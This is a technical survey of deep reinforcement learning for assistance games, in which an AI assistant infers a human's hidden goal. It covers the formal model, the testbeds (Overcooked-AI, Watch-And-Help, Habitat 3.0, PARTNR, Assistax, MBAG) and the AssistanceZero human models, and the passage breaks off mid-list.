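# Scalable deep reinforcement learning for assistance games

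## What an assistance game asks of a learning algorithm

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one party helping another. Its two players, a human and an AI assistant, act in the same environment and share one reward. The reward depends on a goal that only the human knows at the start, so the assistant has to infer from the human's behavior what would help. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described assistance as a decision problem with a hidden goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recast it as a two-player game and proposed that game as a formal account of how to align an AI system with a person's values. For about a decade, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, has since made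 it feasible to solve much larger ones.

In *AssistanceZero*, for example, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) asked sixteen people to each build a house in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break cubic blocks. Each participant followed a transparent blueprint laid over the game. The assistant could not see the blueprint and had to work from only the blocks already in place and the participant's actions. In recorded play, a person outlines the foundation and the assistant digs out the inside. When a person starts the roof and moves on to another part of the house, the assistant continues the roof. In one recording, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too tall. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helps break the others.

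### The game and its parts

Laidlaw and colleagues define the game by these parts:

- a set of states S, where a state s describes everything visible in the environment, such as the blocks and the players' positions;
- two sets of actions, A^H for the human and A^R for the assistant;
- a set Θ of possible goals, where one goal θ might be a blueprint, a recipe or the tests that a piece of code should pass;
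- a shared reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and the goal;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

An episode begins with a random draw of a starting state and a goal from a fixed distribution p(s₁, θ). At each step both players act, both receive the same reward, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the two actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. Write r_t for the shared reward at step t, which is R evaluated at that step's state and actions and at the episode's goal. For a human policy π_H and an assistant policy π_R, the joint expected return over T steps is

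$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right].$$

The expectation averages over goals, starting states and the random choices along the way. An assistant policy that maximizes J for a given human policy is a best response to that human policy.

The assistant's policy, unlike the person's, depends on the whole history of states and actions, because the current state can leave out evidence about the goal. For example, a wall might be three blocks high because nobody has tried a fourth row yet, or because the assistant placed a fourth block and the person broke it. The grid looks the same either way, but in the second case the assistant has good reason to stop at three.

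The human already knows the goal θ, so they have nothing to learn about it from the past. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore write the human policy as π_H(a^H | s, θ), a function of only the state and the goal, as Fern and colleagues had done. This is a simplification, because the human's behavior can also depend on what the assistant believes about the goal. In Minecraft, for example, someone whose helper has plainly misunderstood the goal will act differently from someone whose helper has understood it, even with the same blocks on the ground. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the existence of an optimal human policy that depends only on state and goal, but the result proved there lets the optimal policies depend on the assistant's belief about the goal as well as on the state. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*,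 explicitly include that belief in the human's policy.

### Fixing the human's policy

Suppose a designer chooses one human policy and holds it fixed. The game then becomes a problem for a single agent, because the human's behavior is now part of the environment. If the assistant also had the goal, what remained would be a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice, in which the agent sees the full state before each action. Without the goal it is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state. Each step runs as follows:

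1. The assistant chooses an action from the history so far.
2. The fixed policy produces a human action from the current state and the hidden goal.
3. The environment moves to its next state, and the shared reward accrues.
4. The assistant observes the new state and the human's action, but never θ.

Fern and colleagues picture this as a collection of MDPs, one per goal, all with the same states. The assistant starts each episode in one of them, chosen at random, without knowing which. Laidlaw and colleagues call the result an assistance POMDP, and credit the equivalence to a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues. An optimal policy for the assistance POMDP is a best response to the fixed human policy. The reduction also applies beyond grids of blocks. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses it for language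 assistants, with the conversation as part of the state and messages among the actions.

Everything useful in the history fits into a goal belief, a probability for each possible goal. Bayes' rule updates it after every human action:

$$b_t(\theta) \propto b_{t-1}(\theta)\, \pi_H(a_t^H \mid s_t, \theta).$$

As an invented example, suppose the human is equally likely to want a stone house or a wooden one, and the human policy places a stone block next with probability 0.8 if the goal is stone and 0.2 if it is wood. Seeing one stone block placed raises the assistant's belief in the stone house from 50% to 80%, and seeing another raises it to about 94%. In the assistance POMDP, the human policy therefore determines both how the house will progress and what the assistant can infer about the goal from each move.

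Treating the human's behavior as fixed can make the pair perform worse. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) measured this effect in a simulated cooking game where the human wants either a sandwich or a soup and both players add ingredients. If the human chooses ingredients based only on the recipe and what is already prepared, the assistant faces a POMDP. If the human also plans around what the assistant will infer, the human's behavior depends on the assistant's plan, so the assistant no longer has a fixed environment to solve. In the jointly optimal solution, a human who wants soup starts with the tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't contain, and a human who wants a sandwich signals this by doing nothing for a turn. The jointly optimal pair made the right dish every time, whereas an assistant playing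 a best response to a human who cooked as if alone made the wrong one up to half the time.

That gap is large, but real people have not agreed to any such code in advance, and Malik and colleagues had only a very preliminary pilot study suggesting that people teach this way. Because a designer controls the assistant but not the person, the usual approach is to find a human policy that resembles what people do and then look for a best response to it.

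### Two difficulties

In the assistance POMDP, the assistant must still act well under uncertainty. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if the environment contains no randomness. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and computer scientists do not expect an efficient general method for either. The theorem describes the worst case, though, and its proof uses unusual problems in which the human's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the episode ends, whereas a person building a house gives clues from the first block. The number of goals is a more practical obstacle. With enough of them, no computer can store a belief with one entry per goal, let alone plan separately for each.

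The algorithm also has to predict people. A best response is best only against the human policy that the designer assumed, and a bad assumption can do real damage. Lazarski and Fisac give an example in which a human and a robot use a few blocks to build one of two shapes, A or L. At one point, a block on the side makes progress toward either shape, while a block on top makes progress only toward L. The robot assumes that the human chooses at random among the moves that would be efficient for someone working alone. A side block then has probability 1 if the goal is A and ½ if it is L, so seeing one changes the robot's belief in A from b to 2b/(1+b). If b was below one third, the new belief is still below one half, and the robot continues building L. A block on top would only confirm L, so the human has no move that gets A built. A robot that expected the human to consider how it would react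 would take the side block as a sign of A.

Malik and colleagues' results in the cooking game support the same conclusion. The pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the simulated human acted to teach the assistant, about 70% when the human acted rationally but as if alone, and about 40% when the human acted as if alone and made mistakes. These rates are averages over assistants trained with different human models.

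### A known goal and a hidden goal

Research on AI partners for people often mixes two problems. In known-goal coordination, both players know the goal, and the uncertainty is about the partner's habits. Two cooks who can both read the order still have to stay out of each other's way, and one of them may be slow or careless. In hidden-goal assistance, only the human knows the goal, so the assistant is like a cook who hasn't seen the order. In its review of earlier work, *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) distinguishes studies of cooperation with a suboptimal partner under a known reward from the case where only the human knows the reward.

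With the human policy fixed, the assistant's problem is an MDP if it knows the goal and a POMDP if the goal is hidden. In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), which Laidlaw and colleagues made for their study, a standard learning algorithm easily learned to build houses when it had the blueprint but struggled to help when it did not, so placing blocks was evidently not the hard part. A good result in known-goal coordination is therefore evidence that a method can adapt to a partner's way of working, but little evidence that it can find out what the partner wants. Real assistants need to do both, since they meet people with unfamiliar habits and unstated goals.

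### The scale of earlier work

Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, mostly in small two-dimensional grids. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) used a five-by-five grid with two possible goals, which in one version were collecting lemons and collecting plums. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) had four colored gems as possible goals in a grid of doors and keys, and 6 to 12 household tasks in a simulated home. Fern and colleagues had eight recipes in their kitchen, but they went well beyond ten goals in a file-saving task with 226 possible destination folders. For that task, they estimated the value of each suggestion from simulated user behavior instead of solving the POMDP.

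The cooking game shows why exact methods could only solve very small games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the full game, in which both players' policies must be found, reduces to one large POMDP. Each action in that POMDP specifies what the assistant does and what the human would do under every possible goal, which gives |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| actions. With two ingredients, each player has three options, including doing nothing, so there are 27 combined actions for two recipes, 81 for three and 2,187 for six. The standard exact method took about 4 seconds with two recipes and more than 6 minutes with three, and with four it ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes. Malik and colleagues computed the human's best action directly instead of trying every combination, and solved the six-recipe game in a third of a second, but their method still goes through the goals one at a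 time.

MBAG has roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many for any method to list. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for a repeated version of the game, in which the goal may change every round. Over many rounds, these algorithms secure at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers believe is false. "Efficient" here means that the running time is polynomial in the number of goals, which is still infeasible with 10⁴⁰⁰ of them.

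The larger game is approachable because houses resemble one another. They have floors, walls and roofs, so a network trained on many of them can make sensible guesses about a new one. Relying on this generalization means giving up guarantees.

### The learning methods

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, collects rewards, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm. It plays a batch of episodes, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and shifts the action probabilities accordingly, but limits how far one update can move them. PPO does not plan ahead by simulating what might happen next. To train an assistant with PPO, the designer samples a new goal for each episode,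 uses the human model to choose the human's actions, and updates only the assistant.

A memoryless network receives only the current state and has no access to the history. A recurrent network carries forward a set of numbers and updates them with each new observation, so it can in principle accumulate evidence about the goal. Woodward and colleagues compared assistants of both kinds. A simulated human scored 4.0 points alone, 4.1 with a memoryless assistant (no significant difference) and 4.6 with a recurrent one. When the human lost points for moving, the memoryless assistant raised the score from 1.2 to 2.0, and the recurrent one raised it to 3.6.

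Behavior cloning (BC) trains a network on recordings of people to predict the next action from the situation. It is supervised learning, so it needs no reward. A designer can use it to build a human model or to copy an expert helper. Its errors tend to compound because a slightly wrong action leads to a situation that the recordings do not cover, where the next prediction is worse.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) plans each move by simulating many sequences of actions from the current state. Each simulation continues until it reaches a state the search has not yet examined. MCTS then estimates how good that state is and uses the estimate to update the values of the actions that led there. It runs more simulations on the actions that look promising. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess and Go, combines MCTS with a neural network that suggests moves and evaluates positions. The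 search needs the next state and the reward for every simulated move. In an assistance POMDP, these depend on the human's next actions and on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero, the algorithm of Laidlaw and colleagues, adds learned predictions of both.

Chatbot developers have mostly trained their models differently. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate expert examples of good responses. Finally, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the model's responses, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce responses that the second scores highly. Unlike the human player in an assistance game, the person giving feedback judges the responses without taking part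 in the task.

Supporters of assistance games hope that making reward depend on the person's actual goal, rather than a rater's impression, should weaken the incentive to deceive. An assistant uncertain about the goal would also have a reason to ask questions or wait for more evidence. Supporters also expect assistants to complement what the user is doing over a whole task, whereas RLHF usually rewards one response at a time.

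## Choosing an environment: kitchens, homes and Minecraft houses

An assistant can learn to infer goals only in an environment that hides them from it, and several of the best-known testbeds for AI partners do not. Speed also matters, because a training run can take tens of millions of steps. Volunteers could not supply that many, so the assistant trains with a simulated human and works with real people only in a final test, if at all. Testbeds also differ in how many goals they contain, what actions the assistant can take, how a real person can join, and what researchers measure.

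### Kitchens

Overcooked-AI is a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* because they wanted a game that was hard to coordinate in but easy for deep reinforcement learning to handle. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns a shared reward of 20. A cook has six actions: move in one of four directions, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. The score is the total reward over 400 steps, so 200 points means ten soups.

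There are five kitchen layouts, most of which pose a particular coordination problem:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- Coordination Ring makes them travel between opposite corners without blocking each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages places one cook better for filling pots and the other better for serving.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone.
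- Counter Circuit rewards passing onions over the counter instead of carrying them around it.

Both cooks know the recipe and see the whole kitchen, so their single goal is never hidden, but the agent doesn't know what its partner will do next. Carroll and colleagues give an example from Asymmetric Advantages. The person stands near a finished soup and a stack of dishes, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The best plan is for the person to turn around and add the onion while the agent serves the soup, but the person is probably about to pick up a dish. An agent that expects the person to follow the best plan will go for a dish as well, and nobody will add the onion.

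Later versions of the game generate new layouts automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing five rooms. They test whether it can coordinate in an unfamiliar kitchen, but both cooks still know what to make. In *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024), the two cooks work in separate rooms and can't see into each other's. They prepare one of four dishes, such as a burger with fries, and lose points if one part goes cold while the other is still cooking. The assistant can report its own progress or ask about the person's. The separate rooms give it a reason to do so, but again it has no reason to communicate about the goal.

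Overcooked-AI takes little compute to run. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) measured the original at about 3,400 steps per second. They also rebuilt one of its kitchens so that a graphics processor (GPU) can run many copies at once, and reached 5.6 million steps per second with 1,024 copies. A slower version of the same code runs at about 450 steps per second inside a participant's web browser, which avoids network delays between a key press and its effect. The original also has a web interface, which Carroll and colleagues used to record pairs of people playing together.

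### Homes where the assistant has to work out the goal

Watch-And-Help takes place in VirtualHome-Social, a simulator of furnished apartments. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) describes its two stages. In the first, the assistant watches one recording of a simulated person completing a household task and infers the goal. In the second, it helps that person reach the same goal in a different home, in as few steps as possible. A real person can also control the simulated one. In *PARTNR*, Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) count 1,211 combinations of home and goal in Watch-And-Help. They classify its actions as high-level, meaning the assistant chooses whole actions, such as grabbing a plate, rather than arm movements.

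The recording makes the task easier than an assistance game, because the assistant has seen the whole job done before it has to act. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, removed the recording to create Online Watch-And-Help. The helper now has to infer the goal while the person is already working. It sees the state of the apartment and the person's actions, but not the goal, which is a list of objects, quantities and places. There are five types of task:

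- Setting the table requires one to three place settings, each with a plate, a fork and either a water glass or a wine glass, on one of two tables. This gives 12 goals.
- Loading the dishwasher requires three to seven objects of four kinds, which gives 315 goals.
- Stocking the fridge requires three to seven items of four kinds of food, which also gives 315.
- Preparing a meal requires one to three portions, each with a salmon, an apple and either a cupcake or a pudding, on one of three surfaces. This gives 18.
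- Getting snacks always requires a remote control, a condiment and a bag of chips on the coffee table, so there is one goal.

The figure of 315 is the number of ways to choose three to seven items from four kinds, with repeats allowed (20 + 35 + 56 + 84 + 120). There are 661 goals in total, and the helper doesn't know which type of task it faces. Someone who picks up two forks might be setting either table or loading the dishwasher, and might come back for a third fork.

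Each episode lasts at most 250 steps. The main measure is speedup:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{L_M}{L_H} - 1,$$

where L_M is the number of steps the person needs alone and L_H is the number they need with the helper. If a task takes 120 steps alone and 80 with help, the speedup is 0.5. A useless helper scores 0, and one that gets in the way scores below 0. With a limit of 250 steps, even a disastrous helper can't push the score for a 120-step task below −0.52.

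Speedup measures the team's time, not whether the helper understood the goal. A helper can save steps by a lucky guess, or understand the goal perfectly but arrive too late to help. Puig and colleagues therefore also compare the helper's predicted goal with the true one using an F1 score, which falls when the prediction includes objects the person doesn't want or omits objects they do.

The training set has 6,000 episodes in five apartments, in which a planning program plays the person and completes the task alone. The 100 test episodes take place in two other apartments. Real people can take the planner's place, and ten did so for part of the test set. The paper doesn't report the simulator's speed.

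In two variants, the assistant is uncertain about more than the goal. In the VirtualHome tasks of Ying and colleagues, neither the person nor the assistant knows where everything is, and the two can exchange messages. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Peng, Shu and colleagues, 2024) adds physical limits. The simulated person may use a wheelchair or be unable to reach high shelves, and the helper has to infer both what they want and what they can't do. It sees only from its own viewpoint, so it has to follow the person around to learn this. These limits matter for real assistance because the most useful help is often with whatever the person finds hardest.

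### Homes and care tasks where the assistant is told the goal

*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) introduces a simulator in which a robot and a human-shaped avatar share a home, along with two tasks. In social navigation, the robot has to find a walking person and follow them at a distance of one to two meters. In social rearrangement, which is closer to assistance, the robot and the person move two objects to new places. The robot receives the coordinates of both objects and both destinations at the start. It also receives depth images, its own joint angles, and the person's distance and direction. It does not receive the person's actions or intentions, so it has to work out which object the person is going for and take the other one.

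The robot chooses among ready-made skills for navigating, picking up and placing. Researchers can use perfect versions of these skills or learned ones that sometimes fail. The team succeeds if both objects are in place before time runs out. The other main measure, relative efficiency, compares the team's time with the person's time alone. A team that finishes in half the steps scores 200%, which is the same as a speedup of 1. People can also control the avatar with a keyboard and mouse or in virtual reality. In those sessions, Puig and colleagues also record collisions and the share of objects that the robot moved. One home with a robot and an avatar runs at about 136 frames per second, and 16 homes in parallel on one GPU reach about 1,190.

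PARTNR builds on Habitat 3.0 and adds 100,000 tasks written in ordinary language, across 60 houses. In one task, the players have to bring two cups to the kitchen, fill them and take them to the dining table. Some tasks have to be done in a certain order, and some include steps only the person can do, such as washing dishes. The robot has eight high-level actions: exploring a room, navigating, opening or closing furniture, picking up or placing an object, waiting, and declaring the task done. In the harder setting, it knows the layout of the house but not where the objects are.

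Chang and colleagues used a language model to write both the tasks and the programs that check them. A simulator rejected impossible tasks, and people corrected 1,000 examples, which the model then adapted to other houses. The checking programs return the share of a task's requirements that the players have met and whether the task is complete. Chang and colleagues also measure the number of steps, the share of the work that the robot took over, and the number of actions that contributed nothing. Real people play through a web browser, and 129 took part in the original study.

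PARTNR has a large number of tasks, but it doesn't test goal inference because both players receive the instruction. The instructions can still be ambiguous. For example, one task asks the players to put plants on "the shelf" in a room with two shelves. The checking program accepts either shelf, which is fair to the robot but removes the problem that an assistance game poses, where the person might have one particular shelf in mind and the robot would have to watch or ask to find out which.

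*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2026) is a newer testbed for care robots. It simulates a robot arm that scratches an itch, brushes teeth, feeds someone, washes an arm or lifts a weak arm into position. At each step the robot sets the torque on seven joints rather than choosing from a list of skills, while the simulated person controls either three arm joints or two head joints. To scratch properly, the robot has to press near the right spot with about 3 newtons of force while moving at about 10 centimeters per second.

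The simulated people differ in their disabilities and in how they like the robot to touch them. Some want a firmer touch or slower movement, and some dislike repeated new contacts. Assistax gives both agents these preferences as seven extra numbers in their observations, although the preferences would make a natural hidden goal. The robot also receives the position of the itch relative to its own hand, but it lacks experience with the partner. The benchmark provides 630 trained partners per task. Researchers train a robot with some of them, then compare its reward with those partners to its reward with the others. Assistax has had no real participants so far.

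Assistax's main attraction is speed. With 1,024 copies on one GPU, it simulates about 32,000 to 40,000 steps per second, up to 412 times as many as a single copy of the older Assistive Gym on a CPU. Hinckeldey and colleagues gained this speed partly by leaving out cloth and other soft materials and building bodies and furniture from simple rigid shapes. That limits what a robot trained in Assistax could learn about touching real people.

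### Minecraft houses

MBAG has by far the largest set of hidden goals. Laidlaw and colleagues designed it to meet three requirements. First, the goals should be numerous but share a common structure, as people's real goals do. Second, some ways of helping should require little knowledge of the goal, and others a lot. For example, an assistant can dig out a foundation without knowing much about the goal, since most houses have one, but it has to know the particular house to place the final decorations. Third, a university laboratory should be able to afford the training.

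The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. The assistant sees every block, both players' positions, and who last changed each cell. Only the blueprint is hidden. There is no chat, so the person can communicate only by building and breaking.

At each step a player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, break a block, or place a block of a chosen type. With 1,100 cells, there are 1,100 break actions, 11,000 place actions and seven others, or 12,107. Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000, which appears to include another 11,000 actions for giving blocks to the other player in a version of the game with limited supplies. Either way, most actions are impossible at any moment, because players have a limited reach and can't break air.

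In the version with limited supplies, players have to collect blocks from a palette at one side of the grid. The experiments use unlimited blocks, which makes the assistant's problem harder, because when supplies are limited an assistant can help by fetching blocks even if it doesn't know what the person is building.

The blueprints come from CraftAssist, a dataset of Minecraft houses whose builders could build any house they liked. A blueprint needs an empty margin of one cell on every side, so a house can measure at most 9 × 8 × 8. Many of the originals are larger, and Laidlaw and colleagues scaled them down if they were no more than twice the permitted size. They used separate sets of houses for training and testing, so an assistant can't do well in testing by recognizing a house it has already built. The training houses are only a tiny part of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

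The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current grid s into the blueprint θ. The reward at each step is the fall in that distance:

$$R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta) = d(s_t, \theta) - d(s_{t+1}, \theta).$$

The formula printed in the paper has the two terms reversed, which would punish progress. According to the accompanying text, a correct place or break action should earn +1 and an incorrect one −1.

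In an invented example, the blueprint is a row of three stone blocks and two are already in place, so the distance is 1. In the next step the person places the third stone, while the assistant, expecting a longer row, adds a fourth. The person's action lowers the distance by 1 and the assistant's raises it by 1, so the distance is still 1 and both players receive a reward of 0. Then the person breaks the fourth block. The distance falls to 0 and both receive +1. If the assistant had instead put wood where the third stone belongs, the distance would have risen from 1 to 2, because someone would have to break the wood and then place the stone.

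Without discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to a simple total:

$$r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_T = d(s_1, \theta) - d(s_{T+1}, \theta).$$

The intermediate distances cancel out, so an assistant can't collect extra reward by placing and breaking the same block over and over. The undiscounted total also doesn't depend on who did the work or how long it took. If the person would have finished the house alone within the time limit, a helper that does half the building adds nothing to that total. The assistant has a reason to help only because later rewards count for less, or because the person would otherwise leave the house unfinished after the 1,500 steps of a training episode.

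The reward alone is a poor measure of help. In tests with a simulated human, Laidlaw and colleagues report the percentage of the house the pair completes, the number of blocks the human places or breaks, and the percentage of the house the assistant builds. They compare these results with those of the same human model building alone. A good assistant should leave the house at least as complete while the human does less. Human participants also answered survey questions about the assistant on five-point scales.

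Minecraft is too slow for this kind of training, so MBAG is a separate program in Python and C that reproduces the necessary rules and runs about 100 times as fast on a single processor core. When a person joins, MBAG connects to the real game through Malmo, a Minecraft modification from Microsoft. The person plays ordinary Minecraft, and the software translates their actions into MBAG and the assistant's actions back into Minecraft.

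### How to choose

Of the seven testbeds in the table, only Watch-And-Help, Online Watch-And-Help and MBAG test hidden-goal assistance. The other four test known-goal coordination.

| Testbed | Hidden from the assistant | Goals | Assistant's actions | Simulator speed | How a real person joins | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked-AI | Partner's plan | One recipe, five kitchens | 6 | About 3,400 steps/s; millions on a GPU | Web browser | Reward over 400 steps |
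| Watch-And-Help | Goal, after one recorded demonstration | 1,211 home–goal pairs | High-level household actions | Not reported | Controls the simulated person | Steps to reach the goal |
| Online Watch-And-Help | Goal | 661 | Same as Watch-And-Help | Not reported | Controls the simulated person | Speedup; F1 score of the predicted goal |
| Habitat 3.0 (rearrangement) | Partner's plan | Positions for two objects, given to the robot | Navigate, pick up, place | About 1,190 frames/s with 16 homes | Keyboard and mouse, or virtual reality | Success; relative efficiency |
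| PARTNR | Partner's plan; often object locations | 100,000 written tasks, given to both | 8 high-level actions | No separate figure; uses Habitat 3.0 | Web browser | Success; share completed; steps; work taken over |
| Assistax | Partner's habits | Five tasks, with preferences given to both | Torques on 7 joints | About 32,000–40,000 steps/s | Simulated partners only | Reward with familiar and new partners |
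| MBAG | Blueprint | About 10⁴⁰⁰ | 12,107, or over 20,000 with giving | About 100 times Minecraft | Minecraft, through Malmo | Share of house built; human's actions; assistant's share |

Among the testbeds that hide the goal, Online Watch-And-Help has few enough goals that a computer can list them all and calculate an exact belief over them, given a model of the person. This makes it useful for checking whether an assistant's guesses are sensible. MBAG has too many possible goals to list, so it tests whether a method can generalize. But it has no messages or unseen rooms, so studying when an assistant should ask a question requires an environment closer to Ying and colleagues' version of VirtualHome.

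Speed may decide which environment to choose for studying coordination. At the published rates, simulating 40 million steps would take more than nine hours in Habitat 3.0, about three hours in the original Overcooked-AI, 20 minutes in Assistax, and seven seconds in the fastest kitchen environment. These figures come from different hardware and exclude the time needed to train the neural network, but the differences are large enough to determine how many experiments a small laboratory can repeat.

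Some of the coordination testbeds would be easy to convert into assistance games. In Assistax, removing the seven preference numbers from the robot's observations would force the robot to discover how each person likes to be touched. In PARTNR, a researcher could show the instruction only to the person. Results from these versions would not be comparable with the published results.

None of these testbeds has a goal that changes partway through an episode. The mathematical model behind Online Watch-And-Help includes a probability of moving from one goal to another, but the benchmark draws one goal per episode and keeps it. People change their minds when they see that the fridge is nearly empty or that the roof looks wrong. Training an assistant only on fixed goals does not teach it that earlier evidence about a person's goal can go out of date.

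The goals also have to be ones that a program can check, which is hard even for simple chores. When Chang and colleagues first had a language model write checking programs for PARTNR, only half were correct. Giving the model a corrected program for a similar task raised this to 92%. Nobody has written a program that checks whether a living room feels welcoming. Even in MBAG, participants copy a blueprint from the researchers. The people who built the original CraftAssist houses followed their own ideas, and may well have changed them along the way, but MBAG uses only the finished houses.

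## Building a model of the human from data and planning

AssistanceZero trains an MBAG assistant on about 8 million steps of play, the equivalent of 5,500 full-length episodes. A human model chooses the person's actions throughout, so everything the assistant learns about people comes from that model.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried three ways to build a human model for MBAG. The first is to assume that people play nearly as well as possible and train an agent to do the same, which requires no recordings of people. The second, behavior cloning, is to train a model to imitate such recordings. The third, piKL, combines planning with imitation by searching for rewarding actions while favoring those to which a behavior-cloned policy gives a high probability.

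### Eight models and two scores

The recordings come from five people, who built houses from the training set in 18 episodes. They built alone in nine episodes, and in the other nine an experienced Minecraft player helped them without seeing the blueprint. The builder and helper could watch each other's actions but could not otherwise communicate. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one BC model on the solo episodes, one on the assisted episodes and one on all 18, and then built a piKL model on top of each. They also trained one model with PPO and one with AlphaZero, for a total of eight.

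Cross entropy measures how well a model predicts what people do. At each recorded step, the model gives every possible action a probability. The score is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the person took:

$$\text{cross entropy} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_H(a_t^H \mid s_t, \theta),$$

where N is the number of recorded actions. Lower is better, and one confident wrong prediction can cost a lot. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the person's action a probability of one half would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 1% would score 4.6. Laidlaw and colleagues scored the BC and piKL models by cross-validation, meaning on recordings held out of training.

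The other score is pace. Each model built 1,000 houses alone, and the table compares its progress with that of the human subjects.

| Human model | % built after 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min | Cross entropy, person alone | Cross entropy, person with helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human subjects | 25 | 42 | 80 | 95 | – | – |
| PPO | 79 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 12.23 | 12.24 |
| AlphaZero | 82 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 6.85 | 6.52 |
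| BC-alone | 8 | 13 | 30 | 58 | 2.11 | 2.15 |
| BC-with-assistant | 10 | 18 | 40 | 71 | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| BC-combined | 9 | 17 | 41 | 71 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| piKL-alone | 25 | 40 | 66 | 82 | 2.18 | 2.37 |
| piKL-with-assistant | 26 | 42 | 74 | 92 | 2.25 | 2.29 |
| piKL-combined | 26 | 44 | 75 | 91 | 1.98 | 2.20 |

BC-combined's 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% for the person's actual action, which is good when there are thousands to choose from. PPO's 12.23 corresponds to about one in 200,000. Assigning equal probability to all 20,000-plus actions that Laidlaw and colleagues count, including impossible ones, would have scored about 10.

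### Assuming that people play well

A model that assumes perfect play has no room for mistakes. The usual remedy is Boltzmann rationality, under which people make mistakes but rarely make costly ones:

$$\pi_H(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a)\big).$$

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. If β is 0, the person acts at random, and when β is large, they almost always choose the best action. PPO approximates this model if the designer adds an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for randomness in the choice of action. The designer needs only the reward function, so the model can handle a new blueprint or environment without new recordings.

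In MBAG, the PPO and AlphaZero models built far faster than people. After five minutes, both had built at least 96% of the house, while people had built 42%. The models' poor predictions probably have a different cause, which is that a trained policy tends to settle on a few of the many building orders that earn nearly the same reward. The model then gives almost no probability to a person starting at another corner.

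Such overconfidence can badly mislead an assistant. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.5 to placing a certain block if the goal is a tower, but 0.00001 if it is a cottage. If a person who wants the cottage places that block once by mistake, the assistant's odds in favor of the tower rise by a factor of 50,000.

Boltzmann rationality may be good enough where there are fewer ways to do a task well. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used it to simulate learners when training a drone-racing coach. Each learner's β rose with their skill, which changed after successes and failures at rates that varied between training episodes. The coach's reward depended on how well the learner would later fly alone, so this was not an assistance game. In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes with this coach cut lap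 times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods. Wang and colleagues still call accurate models of learners at different skill levels an open problem.

### Imitating recordings

Behavior cloning can pick up habits that no reward function explains, such as where people like to start or how long they pause. The difficulty in MBAG was to learn them from 18 episodes without memorizing those episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues used four aids, and they tested each by removing it from BC-combined:

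- Data augmentation swaps block types at random, for example turning all the stone into wood in the world, the blueprint and the person's action. Without it, cross entropy on solo play rose from 1.89 to 2.41.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which makes memorizing harder. Without it, the score rose to 2.56.
- A recurrent network gives the model a memory of the episode. Without it, the score rose to 2.13.
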